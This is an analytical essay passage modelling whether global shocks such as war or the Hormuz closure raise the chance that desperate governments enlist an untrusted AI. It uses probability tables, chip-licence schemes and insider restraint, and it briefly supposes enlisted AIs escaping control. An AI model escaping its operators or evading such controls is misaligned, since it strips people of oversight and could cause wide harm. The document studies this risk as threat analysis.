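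A government that signs a chip treaty in good times can withdraw from it during a crisis. North Korea did this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, expelling international inspectors in December 2002 and announcing its withdrawal the next month. The threat of losing chip imports would be even weaker against a leader who expects to lose power this year, because a cutoff would deprive him of next year's chips while those already in his data centres kept running.

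Chips could instead come with digital licences that their makers have to renew. The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, proposed something like this in 2024. If a government broke the rules, its licences would run out and its chips would stop working. But a leader could wait to break the rules until the day after a renewal. With a 90-day licence, he would have almost three months, enough time to try to turn a war around.

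Weekly licences would leave him much less time, but they would make every honest user dependent on a weekly message from abroad, which a cut cable or a sanctions dispute might interrupt. Few governments would willingly expose their hospitals or air defences to that risk. Governments would therefore have an incentive to buy Chinese chips instead, even if those were slower.

The licensing system would not cover chips made before it began. If the world's computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, those chips would provide about 38% of it after one year and 15% after two, even if none failed. Their shrinking share would make secret training runs much harder, but it would hardly affect an actor who needs only a few dozen chips.

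Officials inside the country may be a more reliable restraint than foreign licences. Someone has to install the model, connect it to the missiles and keep the electricity on, and any of these people can refuse, delay or tell an ally. If the plan needs ten people and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, it has a 35% chance of going ahead. Emergency powers weaken this restraint if they let the leader dismiss or imprison those who refuse. A smaller operation also weakens it, since a plan that needs only three people has a 73% chance of going ahead.

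Other countries could try to destroy the AI's servers. Gruetzemacher leaves geopolitics aside but acknowledges that responding to an AI spread across borders will require either cooperation or violations of other countries' sovereignty. Attackers would have to know that the government had enlisted the AI and where it kept the servers. If that government also had nuclear weapons, the attackers might decide that bombing it was a worse gamble than leaving its AI alone.

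## Adding up the effects: when a shock lowers the total risk

A shock can make more leaders desperate while leaving a smaller share of them willing, able or free to enlist an AI. Whether the total risk rises or falls depends on the size of these changes. A simple probability model makes them easier to compare, but all its numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the real quantities.

### Forty actors and one year

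Suppose that N governments, armed groups and companies might one day gamble on an untrusted AI. For each of them, let

- d be the chance of becoming desperate in a given year,
- w be the chance that, once desperate, it chooses to enlist the AI,
- k be the chance that it then has the chips, money, staff and model to do so, and
- u be the chance that nobody stops it.

An actor enlists an AI only if all four things happen, so its chance of doing so in a year is d × w × k × u, or dwku for short. If the actors decide independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − dwku) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one enlistment is therefore

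**1 − (1 − dwku)ᴺ**

Suppose 40 actors each have a 2% chance of becoming desperate in a normal year. If w is 0.4 and k and u are both 0.5, then wku is 0.10, and each actor has a 0.2% chance of enlisting an AI that year. The chance that at least one of the 40 does so is 7.7%. That may be far too high, but the lack of a known case doesn't rule it out, because at 7.7% a year there would still be a 67% chance of getting through five years without an enlistment.

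Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, used the same formula for well-meaning actors. In their model, each actor estimates whether an initiative would benefit everyone, and any of them can carry it out alone. The estimates contain random errors, so a harmful initiative goes ahead if even one actor overrates it enough. If the harm is as large as a typical error, a single actor has a 16% chance of making this mistake. The chance that at least one actor makes it is about 50% with four actors and 97% with 20.

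A desperate leader has to guess how likely the AI is to escape, even though he isn't trying to benefit everyone. If 40 leaders make honest guesses, the ones who enlist the AI will tend to be those who guessed too low, so good judgement on average is little protection. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that actors in this position defer to the group, or ask themselves why nobody else has gone ahead. This advice is sensible for a scientist deciding whether to publish a dangerous discovery, but a leader who expects to be shot next month has little reason to follow it.

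### The break-even rule

Now suppose a shock multiplies each actor's chance of becoming desperate by five, to 10%. If nothing else changes, the chance of at least one enlistment rises to 33.1%. If the shock also multiplies w by 0.7, k by 0.8 and u by 0.6, the chance is only 12.6%. The suppressing effects prevent most of the increase, but the year remains more dangerous than a normal one.

Desperation rises fivefold in this example, so the suppressing factors would have to multiply to one-fifth or less to bring the risk back to normal. They multiply to 0.336, which is not low enough. In general, if a shock multiplies desperation by m, the other factors must multiply to 1/m or less to offset it. This rule is more useful than the percentages because it holds for any number of actors and any starting values, as long as the actors are alike.

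| Year | Desperation multiplied by | Other factors multiply to | Chance of at least one enlistment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 1 | 7.7% |
| Shock that only adds desperation | 5 | 1 | 33.1% |
| Shock with suppressing effects | 5 | 0.336 | 12.6% |
| Shock at break-even | 5 | 0.2 | 7.7% |
| Milder shock with the same suppressing effects | 2 | 0.336 | 5.2% |
| Shock that weakens restraint (u × 1.3) | 5 | 0.728 | 25.3% |

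Reaching one-fifth would be difficult. If w, k and u all fell by the same proportion, each would have to fall by about 42%. But capacity (k) may barely fall in the first year, since chips already in place keep working when production stops. If k fell by only 10%, w and u would each have to fall by more than half.

The milder shock shows an easier way to reach break-even. The suppressing effects in the example outweigh any shock that multiplies desperation by less than about three. Losses that fall equally on rivals can help here, as can rallies, because both may keep leaders from becoming desperate in the first place. (Counting the same rally in both d and w would exaggerate its effect.)

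The shock in the last row gives leaders emergency powers or silences their critics. It cuts willingness and capacity as before, but raises u by 30% instead of lowering it by 40%. That change alone doubles the risk from 12.6% to 25.3%, so the total risk depends heavily on whether a crisis strengthens or weakens restraint.

The risk of losing control also depends on how likely an enlisted AI is to escape. Suppose that chance is 10% in normal times and rises to 20% in a shock because hurried leaders skip their tests. The chance of at least one escape is then 0.8% in a normal year and 2.7% in the shock year with suppressing effects. To keep escapes from becoming more common, the suppressing factors would have to multiply to one-tenth rather than one-fifth.

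### When everyone loses capacity together

The formula treats the actors as independent, but a global shock may hit all of them at once. Suppose a shock that multiplies desperation by five also has a 50% chance of wiping out every actor's capacity to enlist an AI. The chance of at least one enlistment is 33.1% if the actors keep that capacity and zero if they lose it, so the overall chance is half of 33.1%, or 16.6%.

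Suppose instead that the shock is certain to halve each actor's capacity. Each then has a 0.5% chance of enlisting an AI, and the chance that at least one does is 18.2%. The result is the same if each actor instead has an independent 50% chance of losing all capacity.

The average number of enlistments is 0.2 a year whether all the actors keep or lose their capacity together or each actor's capacity is halved separately. But when they keep or lose it together, the enlistments bunch up in the years when everyone still has it. A second enlistment in the same year adds to the average without adding to the chance of at least one. The chance of two or more in a year is 3.0% when the actors keep or lose capacity together, compared with 1.7% when each actor's capacity is halved separately.

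Whether bunching is good or bad depends on how much damage one enlistment can do. It is better for the gambles to fall in the same year if a single escaped AI could cause a global catastrophe, but worse if governments could contain one escaped AI but not three.

The gap between 16.6% and 18.2% is small because each actor is unlikely to gamble. If each had a 5% chance of gambling in the shock year before any loss of capacity, the two figures would be 44% and 64%. Still, it is hard to think of a shock that would take away everyone's capacity. A halt in chip production wouldn't, but a flaw in software that most AI chips depend on might, probably only for a short time.

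### How crises spread and overlap

Research on linked crises helps explain why so many actors might become desperate at the same time. In *Global polycrisis*, Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) argue that a crisis begins when a sudden trigger meets stresses that have built up slowly. In 2008, for example, the trigger was the collapse of Lehman Brothers, and the stresses included risky securities and banks' growing dependence on each other. They use "polycrisis" to mean crises in several global systems that worsen or reshape one another.

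They describe three ways for crises to become linked. Several systems may suffer from the same stress, such as an ageing population that burdens both hospitals and government budgets. A crisis in one system may set off a crisis in another. Or two crises may worsen each other, as when economic turmoil brings nationalists to power who cut trade and deepen the turmoil. They add that a single trigger can start several crises directly, as when Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted both energy and food.

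The closure of Hormuz likewise disrupted both the Gulf states' oil sales and their food imports. Imports supply 77% of the region's rice and 95% of its soybeans, according to figures cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Iran War Ignited a Geoeconomic Firestorm*. A Gulf government could lose much of its income and its food supply in the same week.

Trade may also synchronize countries' crises. *Modeling international crisis synchronization in the World Trade Web* (2012) treats each economy as an oscillator with regular cycles that nudges its trading partners when it reaches a crisis. Countries that trade more with each other should synchronize faster. Real economies don't have such regular cycles, but the model gives a reason to expect desperation to be more correlated across countries in a world with more trade.

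Overlapping shocks can outweigh the suppressing effects. Suppose an energy crisis triples desperation and halves the other factors taken together, so that the risk is about 1.5 times normal. A food crisis then doubles desperation again. If it also halves the other factors, the risk stays at 1.5 times normal. But the energy crisis may have left little more to suppress, because the leader's rally is over and his ministers are already too busy to consider new projects. If the food crisis adds no further suppression, the risk rises to three times normal. Desperation has a limit too, since a leader who is already certain to fall can't become more desperate.

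Restraint may also weaken over time. According to a study of 23 strategies for coping with linked crises, summarised in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Beyond Iran* (2026), the crises can undermine the strategies. For example, misinformation erodes trust, and political fragmentation makes coordination harder. Lawrence and colleagues similarly expect nationalist governments to cooperate less with international institutions. In the model, both effects would raise u.

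This research is less useful on crises that weaken each other. Lawrence and colleagues accept that this sometimes happens, and imagine a stock market crash that causes a communications outage, which then slows panic selling. But they consider self-reinforcing crises the real danger. They note that the World Economic Forum's maps of global risks leave out negative correlations, where one risk makes another less likely. Someone using such a map to think about AI gambles would see how an energy crisis leads to war, but not how it might deprive a government of the power or money to run an AI.

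That omission is a good reason to look for suppressing effects, but it isn't evidence that they are large. The framework consists of causal diagrams with no estimated strengths, so we can't use it to estimate whether a real shock would multiply desperation by two or by ten.

### The order in which effects arrive

A yearly average can hide a dangerous first few months. The table follows a shock over two years, with each factor shown relative to its normal level. Motive combines d and w, so a value of 5 means that five times as many actors as usual become desperate and want to enlist an AI.

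| Half-year | Motive | Capacity | Chance of not being stopped | Combined risk factor | Chance of at least one enlistment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 18.2% |
| Second | 4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.52 | 9.6% |
| Third | 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.26 | 4.9% |
| Fourth | 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.4% |

A normal half-year has a combined factor of 1 and a 3.9% chance of an enlistment. The combined factors for the four half-years add up to 9.38, and the first half-year accounts for 5 of that, so 53% of the expected enlistments fall in the first six months. The chance of at least one enlistment over the two years is 31%, compared with 15% in two normal years.

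The assumed order of effects is plausible for a sudden war. A leader can become desperate on the day of the attack, but his chips keep running and new international rules take months to negotiate. In this example, the risk falls below normal only in the last half-year. Someone who studied only the second year would find slightly fewer gambles than usual and might conclude that shocks make the world safer.

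Restraint in place before a shock would therefore lower the total risk more than a severe shortage that comes late. If the chance of a gamble not being stopped were 0.6 from the first day, the total would fall from 9.38 to 7.02, or by 25%. Removing all capacity in the fourth half-year would cut it by only 6%.

The calculation also depends on desperation peaking early. Suppose the motive factors came in reverse order, 2, 3, 4 and 5, perhaps because governments had large reserves of fuel and money to use up first. The total would be 7.07, about a quarter lower, because most of the desperation would come after capacity and restraint had changed. A slow crisis is therefore more likely than a sudden one to lower the total risk.

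But many crises come in waves. In *Cascade researchers warn of “bad-to-worse” crises in The New Republic*, Homer-Dixon and Collins predicted, as the northern spring planting began in 2026, that the effects of the Hormuz closure would get much worse that summer. About a third of the world's seaborne fertiliser trade passes through the strait. Fertiliser plants in South Asia had closed for lack of gas and sulphur, and China had restricted its exports. A farmer who can't get fertiliser in April has a smaller crop months later, so food prices can rise long after fuel prices do. Forecasters also saw an 80% chance of an El Niño that year, which could damage crops further. Homer-Dixon and Collins noted that food price spikes in 2007–08 and 2010–11 had contributed to riots in many countries.

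A second wave could keep the risk above normal for the full two years. If the motive factors were 5, 4, 5 and 4, the total would rise to 10.82, and the combined factor in the last half-year would be 1.2 instead of 0.6. The second wave might also make different actors desperate than the first did. An oil importer could be in trouble within weeks, while a government that fears bread riots might be safe until the harvest fails.

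### Unequal actors

The basic model also assumes that all 40 actors are alike. In reality, some have thousands of chips and others have none, and a shock may ruin either kind. Suppose a shock gives 20 of the actors a 20% chance of becoming desperate and the other 20 no chance, so the average is still 10%. If the shock also halves the group's total capacity, the risk depends on which actors lose that capacity.

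| Who loses capacity | Chance of at least one enlistment |
|---|---|
| The 20 endangered actors lose all of it | 0% |
| Every actor loses half | 18.2% |
| The 20 safe actors lose all of it | 33.2% |

World totals for chips or money are therefore a poor guide to the danger, and so is knowing which region suffered most. In May, Bazilian (2026) observed in *How the Gulf Energy Crisis Is Reshaping Asian Economies* that the Hormuz closure had hit Asia hardest. But Asia includes countries with very little AI hardware, such as Bangladesh, as well as Japan and South Korea, which have far more.

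A single well-equipped actor can outweigh everyone else. Suppose a shock takes away all the capacity of 39 actors but leaves the fortieth, a government losing a war, fully equipped. That government has a 50% chance of becoming desperate, with w at 0.4 and u at 0.5 as before. Its chance of enlisting an AI is 10%, which is more than the 7.7% for all 40 actors in a normal year. Putting the group's average values into the formula would give a total risk of only 2.2%, because average capacity is close to zero. A war over Taiwan might create a situation like this.

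The other 39 competitors add to the total risk only if a developer can cause a disaster without winning. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which models competition between AI developers, compares two cases. If any competitor can cause a disaster independently, 40 competitors with a 1% chance each produce a total risk of 33%. If only the winner can cause one, and has a 1% chance of doing so, the total risk is 1% regardless of the number of competitors.

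For desperate gambles, the 33% case seems closer to the truth, since an AI could escape from a militia's server just as it could from a superpower's. But an escaped AI might need a lot of computing power to do worldwide harm. If only a few actors could provide it, suppressing gambles by everyone else would reduce the number of enlistments but do little to prevent a catastrophe.

### Gambles that prompt others

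One enlistment can lead to another. If a government puts an untrusted AI in charge of its missiles and starts winning, its enemy has a new reason to do the same. This raises the expected number of enlistments but doesn't change the chance of at least one, because the effect only begins after the first.

Suppose each enlistment in a normal year, including the prompted ones, prompts 0.1 others on average. The expected number of enlistments rises from 0.08 to about 0.09. Now suppose a shock makes five times as many actors desperate, so that each enlistment prompts 0.5 others. Without any suppressing effects, the expected number rises from 0.4 to 0.8, which is nine times the normal figure rather than five times. If each enlistment prompted one or more others, the gambles could keep spreading until few capable actors were left.

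Suppressing effects also reduce the total more when one gamble prompts others. Halving everyone's capacity in the shock year would halve both the number of actors who gamble unprompted, to 0.2, and the number that each enlistment prompts, to 0.25. The expected total would fall by two-thirds, from 0.8 to 0.27. The break-even point stays at one-fifth, provided that the same shortages and overseers affect the actors who copy others.

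The mere suspicion that a rival is gambling can provoke a response. Bostrom and colleagues describe the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium might make a very powerful bomb and at first decided to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out because he thought German scientists were probably working on one. He later joined the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, but left after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Germany's armaments minister had given up on a bomb in 1942. A desperate leader who hears a rumour that his enemy has enlisted an AI may have even less time than Rotblat had to check it.
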